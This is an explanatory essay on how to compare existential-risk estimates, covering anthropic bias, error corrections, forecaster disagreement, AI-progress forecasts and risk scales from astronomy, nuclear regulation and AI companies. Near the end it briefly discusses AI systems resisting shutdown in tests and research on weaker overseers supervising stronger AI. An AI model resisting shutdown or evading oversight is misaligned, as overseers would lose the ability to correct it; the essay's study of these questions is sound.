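The historical record contains no disasters that would have prevented the people now studying it from existing. Researchers call this gap the anthropic shadow.

Suppose a giant eruption happens on 500 of 1,000 Earth-like planets over some long period. If each eruption has an 80% chance of killing everyone, it wipes out the inhabitants of 400 planets. People survive on the other 600, and 100 of those planets have had an eruption. Geologists there would find evidence of an eruption on one planet in six, although the true rate was one in two. The record is least reliable for the deadliest events, because geologists would find the correct rate if eruptions were harmless and no eruptions at all if they were always fatal.

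This bias matters more for natural extinction risks than for nuclear war. It can affect Ord's argument from humanity's survival through 2,000 centuries of natural hazards, because nobody would have been left to observe an extinction. It has less effect on the evidence from decades without a nuclear war, since most nuclear wars would leave survivors who could record them.

Near misses can supply some of the missing data. The asteroids in the earlier example hit Earth at a rate of 0.004 a year, so a century of records would probably include no strikes. But a circle with five times Earth's radius has 25 times its area, so, ignoring gravity, about ten such asteroids should pass through it in a century. Astronomers could estimate the strike rate from those ten passes. Beard and colleagues cite Gordon Woo's argument for using near misses, and other researchers have used them for nuclear war. AI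 has no equally clear measure of a near miss, because people disagree about which incidents could have grown into a catastrophe.

### The chance that a calculation is wrong

A calculated probability is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much this matters when the calculated risk is very small. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. A scientist who calculates a risk of one in a billion has estimated P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The catastrophe could happen with a sound argument or with an unsound one. These cases don't overlap, so their probabilities add:

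P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose that the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being unsound, and that the risk is one in 1,000 if it is. The total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

or about one in a million. That is a thousand times the calculated risk, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

Ord and colleagues think a one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw may be optimistic. They cite an estimate that biomedical journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of their papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

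An argument can fail at three levels, and they give historical examples of each:

- Theory. Lord Kelvin calculated that Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because he didn't know that radioactivity heats its interior.
- Model. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test left out the contribution of lithium-7, so they predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15.
- Calculation. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

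The argument is sound only if its theory, model and calculation all hold. If the theory has a 99.9% chance of being adequate, the model a 99% chance given the theory, and the calculation a 99.9% chance, the argument has a 98.8% chance of being sound.

#### The particle colliders

*Probing the Improbable* takes its main example from particle physics. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven, some people feared that it could produce strangelets, hypothetical particles that might convert the Earth into a different kind of matter. Physicists noted that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the stars, and from this they calculated a risk of less than 2 in a billion for each year of operation. The calculation took about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about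 0.3%.

The argument did have a flaw, which involved the anthropic shadow. It counted Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but everyone alive to consider the question lives on a planet that has survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years, and corrected for it using a model of when planets formed. If collisions often destroyed planets, most observers would live early in the universe's history, so our living on a planet that formed fairly late suggests that such disasters are rare. Their corrected risk was below one in a trillion a year, lower than the original figure, so the flaw turned out to be harmless, though many capable people had missed it.

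Physicists gave three arguments that the larger collider at CERN, near Geneva, would not create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Any such black hole should evaporate at once. If it didn't, it should keep its electric charge, and cosmic rays would long ago have made similar ones that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. If it neither evaporated nor stayed charged, it would either grow too slowly to matter or belong to a kind that would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. If three independent arguments each had a 1% chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. These three share some physics, so they provide less assurance than independent arguments would, but still much more than a single argument.

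Ord and colleagues nevertheless wanted more analysis. If people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and a disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, the highest acceptable probability of disaster was about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the safety case had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and Ord and colleagues saw no good argument for a number that low.

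Their own argument is weakest on that conditional probability. A flawed proof of safety doesn't make something dangerous, and the Brookhaven flaw left the risk lower than before. If the probability of disaster given a flaw is one in a million instead of one in 1,000, a calculated risk of one in a billion only doubles. No calculation supplies this number, so even the most technical estimate of a tiny risk includes somebody's judgement.

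They do answer two other objections. The first is that an unknown error could just as easily mean the risk is lower than calculated. That is true of a moderate probability, but when the calculated risk is one in a billion, almost any alternative is higher. The second is that their own paper might be mistaken. Even if it has only a 10% chance of being right, a weighted average of the two answers in the first example is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the calculated risk.

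### Why the correction is lopsided

The same allowance for error has very different effects on large and small probabilities. This table applies the one in 1,000 chance that the argument fails, and the one in 1,000 risk if it does, to four probabilities.

| Stated probability | After the correction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | About 1 in a million | 1,000 times higher |
| 1 in a million | About 2 in a million | Twice as high |
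| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | None |
| 10% | 9.99% | Almost none |

In Ord's table, an asteroid or comet is 1,000 times as likely as a stellar explosion to cause an existential catastrophe. After the correction, it is only twice as likely. The ratio of AI risk to asteroid risk is still about 50,000, down from 100,000. Ord's entries are overall judgements, so they may already allow for such errors, but a bare calculation does not. Ranking two hazards whose calculated risks are both far below one in a million therefore makes little sense, but comparing either with a risk of several percent is usually safe.

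The reasoning behind a judgement about AI has far more than a one in 1,000 chance of failing. Allowing for this chance of error can raise a tiny probability a thousandfold, but it cuts a large one by a factor of ten only if the reasoning is almost certainly wrong. If the reasoning behind a 10% estimate has a 50% chance of being worthless, and the risk would then be 0.1%, the corrected estimate is 5.05%, about half the original. To get below 1%, a reader would have to be more than 90% sure that the reasoning was worthless.

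This gives a large estimate some protection only if there is a positive reason to believe the reasoning behind it. Otherwise anyone could make a risk seem serious by announcing a large number. titotal calls a related mistake "humility bias". In his example, a man who knows little about volcanoes thinks it would be overconfident to rule out an eruption at Yellowstone, so he gives it a 5% chance in the next 50 years. Scientists put the chance of a caldera-forming eruption at about 1 in 14,000, so his estimate is about 700 times too high.

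### How far judgements spread

The tournament's data allow a test of this bias, because participants also estimated the extinction risk from natural hazards other than pathogens. At least one in twenty of those who gave a figure above zero put this risk at about 1% or more by 2100. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived an upper limit from the long survival of the genus *Homo*, which comes to about 0.009% over the same 78 years, so these estimates are over a hundred times too high by that measure. Even allowing for the anthropic shadow and the fragility of modern societies, 1% is hard to defend. Some who gave high figures for AI may have overestimated small probabilities in the same way.

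For AI, the middle 90% of non-zero extinction forecasts ran from about 0.0001% to 37%, a factor of roughly 400,000. For nuclear weapons, they ran from 0.0007% to 4%, a factor of nearly 6,000. Forecasters don't always agree more when the evidence is better, as it is for natural hazards, where the factor was about 66,000.

Because the answers are so far apart, the choice of average matters a lot. The geometric mean of *n* answers is the *n*th root of their product, and a few high answers raise it much less than they raise the ordinary mean. The table gives the annual extinction rates implied by participants' forecasts for 2100, leaving out zeros.

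| Average | AI | Nuclear weapons | AI ÷ nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.12% | 0.021% | 5.8 |
| Median | 0.013% | 0.0013% | 10 |
| Geometric mean | 0.0055% | 0.00094% | 5.8 |

The probability for AI is 6 to 10 times the probability for nuclear weapons when both figures use the same kind of average. But the mean for AI is about 130 times the geometric mean for nuclear weapons, while the mean for nuclear weapons is almost four times the geometric mean for AI. Also, multiplying the medians for each step in a chain doesn't generally give the median for the whole chain.

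The table leaves out the zeros because a single zero would make the geometric mean zero. Seven participants gave AI a zero probability of causing extinction by 2100, and ten said the same of nuclear weapons. Most of them were superforecasters. Taken literally, a probability of zero could never be changed by any evidence, because Bayes' theorem multiplies the starting odds, and zero times anything is zero. Most of these forecasters probably meant "too small to bother with", but that could be one in 10,000 or one in a billion.

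A flat denial can also mean that someone hasn't thought the question through. Beard and colleagues describe how David Manheim asked infectious-disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people. They tended to say this could never happen. Manheim then asked them for a fundamental reason why it was impossible and what properties such a disease would need. After that, only one still called it impossible, arguing that public health measures would always be enough.

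People usually give a higher total probability when asked about a risk in parts, an effect called unpacking bias. Someone might give engineered pandemics a 3% chance. Asked separately about terrorists, military programmes, laboratory accidents and lone individuals, the same person might say 1.5% for each, which adds up to 6%. Each item reminds them of something they had overlooked, and people are also reluctant to give very small numbers. If a source estimates four kinds of pandemic separately but gives AI a single estimate, its pandemic total is likely to be inflated relative to its AI figure.

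Errors in separate steps also widen the range. Suppose five steps each have a probability known only to within a factor of three either way. If all five were wrong by that full factor in the same direction, the product would be off by a factor of 3^5, or 243. Independent errors partly cancel, so a more typical error is a factor of about 3^√5, or 12. This is why Beard and colleagues warn that multiplying the extremes overstates the uncertainty. The larger figure becomes relevant if the same bias, such as a reluctance to say "1%", affects every step.

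### Forecasters who have read each other

Averaging many people's answers removes individual errors only if those errors are independent. titotal imagines a well-known researcher who makes up a figure of 5% for a new danger. Other people read it and settle on similar figures, until 5% becomes the moderate position. If the researcher had written 0.1%, the consensus might have formed around that figure instead.

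Averaging forecasts helps less when the forecasters' errors are correlated, and a formula shows roughly how much less. If *n* forecasters' errors have equal variance and a pairwise correlation of *ρ*, their average is as reliable as the average of *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, 100 forecasters are equivalent to 100 ÷ 50.5, or about two, independent ones. Surveying another 900 people from the same circle would barely make the average more reliable.

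Estimates from people who don't specialize in these risks are hard to interpret for a different reason. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to learn the arguments. Only the first explanation would be a reason to give informed answers more weight.

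Disagreement between experts is also only part of the uncertainty. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, separated the variation in experts' forecasts about AI into differences between experts and each expert's own uncertainty. Each source made up about half of the total. A survey that reports only how far experts' best guesses differ can therefore miss about half of the uncertainty, even if the experts are independent.

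#### Paying people to predict each other

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes reciprocal scoring, the method behind the tournament's bonuses for predicting other people's forecasts. An organiser randomly assigns accurate forecasters to separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median answer. The organiser can score the teams within days, even on a question about 2100. If both teams are careful and have the same evidence, each team's best prediction of the other's answer should be its own best guess at the truth. The rules have to discourage collusion and lazy guessing, which could also produce matching answers.

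Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock report that, on short-run questions, forecasters' scores for predicting other people's forecasts are highly correlated with their actual accuracy, but they advise treating these scores as imperfect proxies. The method rewards forecasters for matching everyone else's forecast even when it is wrong. Someone who believes that a risk is 20% but expects the other team to say 1% can expect the best score by predicting 1%.

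Karger and colleagues report that tournament participants who were strongly concerned about AI gave especially extreme long-range forecasts but ordinary short-range ones. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts for AI. The organisers suggest that people look more freely for evidence that confirms their views when no result that could embarrass them is due soon. This is plausible, but people who correctly expected the danger to come decades later would show the same pattern in their own forecasts. They could also misjudge what other forecasters think, whether their beliefs about AI were true or false.

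### The record on AI progress

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an early test by Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress the most, and continued to do so in the second year, by which time machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved. The Metaculus community and Steinhardt had the best-calibrated forecasts.

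The 2022 tournament produced the same pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute published these probabilities in 2025, after the outcomes were known. MATH consists of competition math problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice test across dozens of subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
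| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four outcomes reflect the same improvement in language models, so together they favour the experts by much less than the factor of about 65 that the ratios would multiply to if the tests were independent. Reciprocal scoring couldn't have corrected the error, because anyone who expected the gold medal would have scored best by predicting that the others didn't expect it.

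The forecasters overestimated progress in some technologies. Superforecasters expected 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to be captured from the air by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that continued the current trend, partly because many of the questions concerned rare events or slow changes.

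Newer forecasts have also underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers the round from November and December 2025. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, and the institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. A commenter pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five, and that four earlier models had already solved three between them. AI capabilities therefore improved less than the scores suggest, but AI still reached the score forecast for the end of 2030 about five years early.

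In a later round, from April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest software task AI could complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a skilled person would need. When the round began, the longest was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster forecast was 3.5. An early version of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

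Both groups have since raised their expectations of AI's effect on society, the superforecasters by about twice as much as the experts. The median superforecaster now expects AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, and the median expert expects this by 2030. But superforecasters still expect a slightly smaller effect on society than the experts, and when the two groups disagreed in the surveys up to December 2025, the experts tended to predict more progress.

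### From test scores to extinction

The fact that someone underestimated AI progress is only partial evidence that they also underestimated the risk of extinction from AI, because that risk depends both on when sufficiently advanced AI arrives and on what happens afterwards. Test scores are evidence about the arrival date, but they are much weaker evidence about whether people could control such a system, or whether one that escaped control would kill everyone.

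Faster progress should therefore raise the superforecasters' 2022 figure for AI extinction, but only towards 1%, their median estimate if AGI arrives by 2070. The olympiad result doesn't test that 1%. In the tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-run risk, so the data don't support a simple rule for choosing whom to believe. Beard and colleagues add that superforecasters' advantage shrinks considerably for events more than a year away, and no one has a track record of forecasting events 75 years away.

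Waiting for the outcome won't settle the dispute either. The AI specialists gave a 0.02% chance of extinction by AI by 2030, and the superforecasters gave 0.0001%. Extinction would be decisive evidence for the specialists' higher estimate, but nobody would be left to learn from it. If humanity is still here at the end of 2030, the specialists will have given that result a probability of 99.98% and the superforecasters 99.9999%, so the evidence will favour the superforecasters by a negligible factor of 1.0002.

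Forecasters need earlier events to which the two sides assign different probabilities, and whose outcomes should change their minds about extinction. In a separate project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would shift their views the most. Many of the short-run questions in the 2022 tournament had not served this purpose, because experts and superforecasters gave similar answers to them despite disagreeing strongly about extinction.

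A question is more useful to a forecaster if its answer would change their estimate more. Suppose one forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that AI systems will resist being shut down in realistic tests if AI is on course for catastrophe, and a 20% chance if it isn't. Seeing such resistance would multiply this person's odds of catastrophe by four, raising a 5% estimate to about 17%. If another forecaster thinks resistance is equally likely either way, the same result would leave their estimate unchanged. The two could give resistance the same overall probability and still learn different things from seeing it. A high score on a mathematics test would probably change neither estimate much.

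AI systems may soon produce many of these forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) finds that the best systems are now about as accurate as superforecasters on questions that resolve soon enough to score. These systems could make short-run forecasts much cheaper, but they have no better record on extinction than people do.

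### Stating confidence separately

A percentage alone doesn't show whether it came from astronomical observations or from someone's judgment. *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018) recommends giving a separate measure of confidence with each probability. The UN's climate panel already does this, using words such as "likely" for the probability of a finding and "confidence" for the quality of the evidence and how much experts agree.

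Confidence in an estimate affects how much new evidence should change it. Suppose that two hazards each have an estimated 10% chance of causing a disaster in a given trial. The first estimate comes from 100 disasters in 1,000 trials, while the second is a judgement that deserves about as much weight as one disaster in ten trials. If each hazard then causes a disaster in its next trial, the first estimate rises to 101 in 1,001, or 10.1%, and the second to 2 in 11, or 18%. Someone choosing today can treat the two original estimates as equal. Someone planning for the next decade should expect to revise the second far more often, and should check how old it is before comparing it with other estimates.

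## Test the proposed common scales

Astronomers, nuclear regulators and AI companies each rate danger on their own scale. Each scale works because everyone using it deals with the same kind of object, which is also why it doesn't carry over to other technologies. Other proposals, such as counting expected deaths or using a fixed unit of existential risk, are meant to cover every danger, but they require information that most published estimates leave out.

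### Asteroids and the background rate

Astronomers regularly find asteroids with a remote chance of hitting Earth decades from now. To decide which ones deserve more telescope time, they use the Palermo scale, which Chesley, Chodas and colleagues (2002), in *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts*, define as

PS = log₁₀ [*p* ÷ (*f* × *T*)]

Here *p* is the probability of the impact and *T* is the number of years until it would happen. The background rate, *f*, is the average number of impacts on Earth per year with at least that much energy. For an impact of *E* megatons of TNT, Chesley and colleagues use *f* = 0.03 × *E*^(−4/5), which approximates a rate derived largely from craters on the Moon. A score of 0 means the impact is as likely as a random impact of at least that energy during those *T* years. Each point is a factor of ten, so a score of −2 means the impact is 1%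 as likely.

A higher score doesn't mean a more probable impact. Early observations gave 2000 SG344, an object about 40 metres across, a 1 in 500 chance of hitting Earth in 2030. They gave 2001 VK5, which is almost a kilometre across, a 1 in 110,000 chance of hitting in 2011. Yet VK5 scored higher, at −0.6 against SG344's −2.6. Objects with at least SG344's energy hit Earth about every 36 years, whereas impacts on the scale of VK5 happen about every 240,000 years, so VK5's chance of impact was larger relative to the usual rate.

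Distant dates also lower the score. The asteroid Eros has about a 5% chance of hitting Earth over the next few billion years, but it scores only −2.2. NASA's guide, *The Palermo Technical Impact Hazard Scale*, describes events that score below −2 as having no likely consequences.

To get a probability of extinction from a Palermo score, an astronomer would have to multiply by the background risk to recover *p*, then estimate how likely such an impact is to kill everyone, which the score doesn't measure. For a hypothetical impact exercise, NASA (2026) used a separate model to estimate how an asteroid would break up, how much damage the blast, heat and any tsunami would do, and how many people they would affect. An extinction estimate would also have to consider whether the survivors could feed themselves. Even within astronomy, NASA's guide says there is "no convenient conversion" between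 the Palermo scale and the Torino scale, which astronomers use for the public. The Torino scale runs from 0 to 10 and ignores how far away the impact date is.

AI has no background rate to divide by. Measuring one takes many comparable events over a long period in which the rate stayed roughly constant, but nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, and the systems that might cause one keep changing. Dividing by the natural extinction rate is possible, but it does not help compare technologies because the rate is the same for all of them. Ord estimates the total natural risk over a century at 1 in 10,000, so his figures would give AI a score of 3 and nuclear war a score of 1. The two-point gap is the logarithm of the 100 to 1 ratio between his original estimates.

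### Core damage per reactor-year

Nuclear regulators use core-damage frequency, the probability that an accident damages a reactor's core during one year of operation. *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) compares national targets. A common benchmark is 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, but the American and Japanese regulators have an objective of 1 in 10,000, and the Dutch limit is 1 in a million. Regulators in Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden set no numerical criteria.

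The figure is for one reactor, so the risk to the world depends on the number of reactors. If 400 reactors each had a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year and failed independently, the chance of at least one core-damage accident would be 0.4% a year and 33% over a century. At 1 in 10,000, it would be 3.9% a year and 98% over a century. Reactors on the same site don't fail independently, as the Fukushima accidents showed in 2011, and Gordon and colleagues report growing interest in goals for whole sites.

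Core damage doesn't necessarily kill anyone, so regulators also look at the frequency of large radioactive releases and the risk of death to people nearby. The American goal is for a plant to add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of sudden death from other accidents, which usually means adding no more than 5 in 10 million a year. EPRI, an industry research institute, finds significant margins between the American health goals and the targets for core damage and early releases that engineers use in their place. A plant that only just met the targets could be much safer for its neighbours than the goals require. None of these measures covers extinction, which a reactor accident has no plausible way to cause.

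Regulators also distrust very low results. *NUREG-1150*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's study of five American plants, advises caution about core-damage frequencies below 1 in 100,000 because of remaining uncertainties in the analysis, even though reactors have known parts and thousands of reactor-years of experience. An equivalent for AI would first need a unit to count, which could be a trained model, a running copy of it or a company's whole deployment. Copies of one model also share its faults, so their failures would be even less independent than those of reactors on one site.

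### Capability levels and "very low" risk

AI companies mostly rate what a model can do. OpenAI's highest level for cybersecurity is "Critical". OpenAI explained in August 2026 that a model reaches this level if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra met this threshold and therefore needed stronger safeguards during development and before release. Astra is the company's first model at this level, according to the accompanying safety report, called a system card (OpenAI, 2026).

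The Critical level describes what a model can do, but how much harm follows also depends on who can use the model and what stops them. Suppose, hypothetically, that a Critical model succeeds in 50% of unblocked attempts to attack a power grid, but safeguards block 99.9% of attempts. A less capable model succeeds in only 5% of unblocked attempts, but its safeguards block only 90%. Each attempt then has a 0.05% chance of success with the Critical model and a 0.5% chance with the weaker one, so the model with the higher rating can pose the smaller risk. To estimate the probability of extinction from either figure, an analyst would also need the number of attempts, the chance that a successful attack spreads into a global disaster, and the chance that nobody survives it.

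Anthropic also gives verbal ratings. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's "alignment risk", the risk from the model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend, as "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. A month later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compared that model with Claude Fable 5, whose risk Anthropic had already rated "very low", and reported no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. This kind of comparison helps someone decide whether to release the next model. But if the rating for Fable 5 was too optimistic, the rating for Opus 5 probably is too.

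A reader can't convert "very low" into a percentage without knowing which probabilities it covers. If "very low" meant anything below 0.1%, one model with that rating could be a thousand times as dangerous as another. The rating also applies to one model at a time. Fifty models with independent risks of 0.01% each would have a combined risk of about 0.5%, which is higher than the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI extinction by 2100.

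### Asking one panel, or splitting one event

The simplest way to put several technologies on one scale is to ask the same people about all of them, with the same outcome and date. The 2022 tournament came close, but moved its pathogen questions to a separate survey. A shared panel removes differences in wording but not errors its members share, and the result still depends on whom the organisers count. Hadshar reports that the 16 superforecasters who were best at predicting other people's answers had a median of 0.088% for AI extinction by 2100, less than a quarter of the 0.38% for all superforecasters. Their nuclear figure was probably lower too, because people who did well on this measure tended to give lower extinction risks in general. If it was instead the same as the whole group's 0.074%, their AI estimate would be only slightly higher than their nuclear one.

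A panel also gives no rule for translating an outsider's estimate. For example, multiplying Ord's 0.1% for nuclear war by the superforecasters' AI-to-nuclear ratio of about 5 gives 0.5% for AI, a twentieth of Ord's actual estimate.

Metaculus' chain of conditional questions has the advantage that an error in its first number, the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause, cancels out of a comparison between two technologies. If *C* is that chance, *a* and *b* are the shares of such catastrophes due to AI and nuclear war, and *x* and *y* are the chances that each kind of catastrophe goes on to near extinction, then the ratio of the two risks is

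(*C* × *a* × *x*) ÷ (*C* × *b* × *y*) = (*a* × *x*) ÷ (*b* × *y*)

so two people can disagree about how dangerous the century is and still agree on this ratio. They do have to agree on how to assign a disaster with several causes, and on *x* and *y*, for which there is very little evidence.

The method has not given stable results. According to *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, forecasters in June 2022 put the chance of near extinction at 1.56% from AI and 0.06% from nuclear war, a ratio of 26 to 1. By September 2023 the AI figure had risen to 3.39% and the nuclear figure was still 0.06%, so the ratio was about 56 to 1. Forecasters had raised the chance of a nuclear catastrophe from 1.87% to 2.86%, but the implied chance that such a catastrophe would kill nearly everyone had fallen from 3.2% to 2.1%, which left the near-extinction figure unchanged. Rounding in the 0.06% figure alone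 means the later ratio could be anywhere from about 52 to 62.

The points system is also a problem. A commenter quotes a Metaculus user's half-joking advice to give extinction the lowest possible probability, because nobody will be around to lose points if it happens. Another commenter replies that hardly any user will be alive and still care about their points in 2100, and puts the chance at roughly 1 in 10,000. If some forecasters follow the advice, it would lower all the extinction figures but should distort the ratio between two technologies much less.

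### Expected deaths and severity curves

An analyst can multiply each outcome's probability by its death toll and add up the results. This seems to avoid having to choose a severity threshold, such as extinction or a smaller catastrophe, which any probability of catastrophe depends on, but it requires an average death toll, and a modest change in that average can reverse the ranking of technologies.

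The superforecasters gave AI a 2.13% chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, including a 0.38% chance of extinction. For nuclear weapons, the figures were 4% and 0.074%. The table counts extinction as 8 billion deaths, the assumed world population, and shows results for two possible average death tolls in catastrophes short of extinction.

| Average toll when people survive | Expected deaths from AI | Expected deaths from nuclear weapons |
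|---|---|---|
| 10% of humanity | 44 million | 37 million |
| 20% of humanity | 58 million | 69 million |

AI is worse if the average toll is below about 14% of humanity, and nuclear war is worse above that. Tournament forecasters weren't asked for this average, and it could easily differ between the two technologies. Giving extra weight to extinction because it also prevents future generations would make AI look worse relative to nuclear war. If extinction counted as ten times worse than the deaths alone, the second row would become 332 million for AI and 122 million for nuclear weapons. The calculation therefore requires a moral judgement about future people as well as an estimate of the death toll.

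A frequency-severity curve shows, for every death toll, how likely a disaster is to kill at least that many people, instead of reducing the risk to one number. The tournament's figures give two points on each curve. If we join them with straight lines on logarithmic axes, the curves for AI and nuclear weapons cross at about 1.5 billion deaths, with nuclear weapons having the higher probability below that toll and AI above it. These curves are probably the most accurate picture of what the superforecasters believed, but because they cross, they don't give a single answer about which risk is larger.

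Some regulators draw a limit on such curves. Gordon and colleagues report a Dutch rule that the annual frequency of a reactor accident that kills *n* people may not exceed 0.001 ÷ *n*², which is 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths. For the same number of deaths, the British regulator sets a level of 1 in 100,000 that new facilities should at least meet and an objective of 1 in 10 million.

Extending the Dutch line to 8 billion deaths would allow one extinction every 64 billion trillion years, because the limit falls with the square of the death toll. A limit that started from the same point at ten deaths but fell only in proportion to the toll would allow one every 80 trillion years, 800 million times as often. Reactor accidents give no reason to prefer either line at that scale, and the extinction risk from natural hazards alone may well exceed both limits.

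### Grids and very small units

National risk registers use a coarser version of the same idea, a grid of likelihood against impact. Britain's 2023 *National Risk Register* has five likelihood bands, from below 0.2% to above 25%, and five impact levels, the highest starting at 1,000 deaths. Officials assess a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, over five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for malicious acts.

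Such a grid is useful for comparing floods with power cuts, but not for comparing existential risks. Everything in Ord's table would be in the top impact level, along with any industrial accident that killed more than 1,000 people. Spread evenly over a century, purely to test the grid, his 10% for AI comes to about 0.5% in five years, which is in the second-lowest band. Nuclear war comes to 0.005% and asteroids to 0.000005%, both in the lowest band. AI would therefore be only one band above nuclear war despite a hundredfold difference in probability, and nuclear war and asteroids would share a band despite a thousandfold difference. In the 2023 register, AI isn't on the grid because the government classed it as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge rather than a sudden emergency.

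Some funders and researchers use very small units instead. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so lowering existential risk from 10% to 9.99% is a reduction of one basis point. A "microdoom" is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe, or a hundredth of a basis point. These units resemble the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death, which lets people compare skydiving with surgery because the risk of each can be estimated from recorded numbers of jumps, operations and deaths.

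Measuring existential risk in basis points makes small changes easier to write down, but each figure still depends on the framework of whoever estimated it. Suppose one project removes 1% of all AI risk and another removes 1% of all nuclear risk. On Ord's estimates, the AI project reduces existential risk by 10 basis points and the nuclear project by 0.1. On the superforecasters' extinction estimates, the reductions are 0.38 and 0.074. If the AI charity used Ord's numbers and the nuclear charity used the superforecasters', the AI project would look 135 times as effective. If both used the superforecasters' numbers, it would look 5 times as effective. The unit is helpful if the funder makes every applicant use the same table of risks, but otherwise it makes unlike estimates look comparable.

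### Safety limits from other industries

In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can ignore it. He suggests commercial aviation as a rough standard for AI. There are about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or around one accident per 10 million flights. He calls this rate "a very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from an AI that could threaten humanity.

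It is hard to decide what counts as a flight. It could be the release of a model, a year of operation or the whole transition to advanced AI, and the limit for a century would differ enormously depending on the choice. If one in 10 million applied to the century as a whole, every risk in Ord's table would fail except stellar explosions. Asteroids would be ten times over the limit and AI a million times over. This is a reason to take AI seriously, as Price intended, but a test that nearly every risk fails is not much use for ranking them. Comparing how far each risk exceeds the limit would only compare the original estimates again.

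A risk limit also doesn't measure the actual risk. Price recalls that NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a space shuttle per launch, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed after the *Challenger* disaster thought the real chance was about 1 in 100. Comparing one technology's target with another's estimated risk could make the first technology look a thousand times safer than it is.

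In 2025, Max Tegmark and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people lose control of a highly advanced AI. It is named after the physicist Arthur Compton, who, by a later account, would have stopped the first nuclear test if the chance of setting the atmosphere on fire had been more than about three in a million. Tegmark put the constant at about 90%.

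The proposal appears in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, which studies whether weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. The researchers had models play four simple games, including a debate and a search for hidden flaws in computer code. They estimated that the best arrangement of overseers would succeed against a system 400 points stronger on a chess-style rating about half the time in the debate and roughly a tenth of the time in the other three games.

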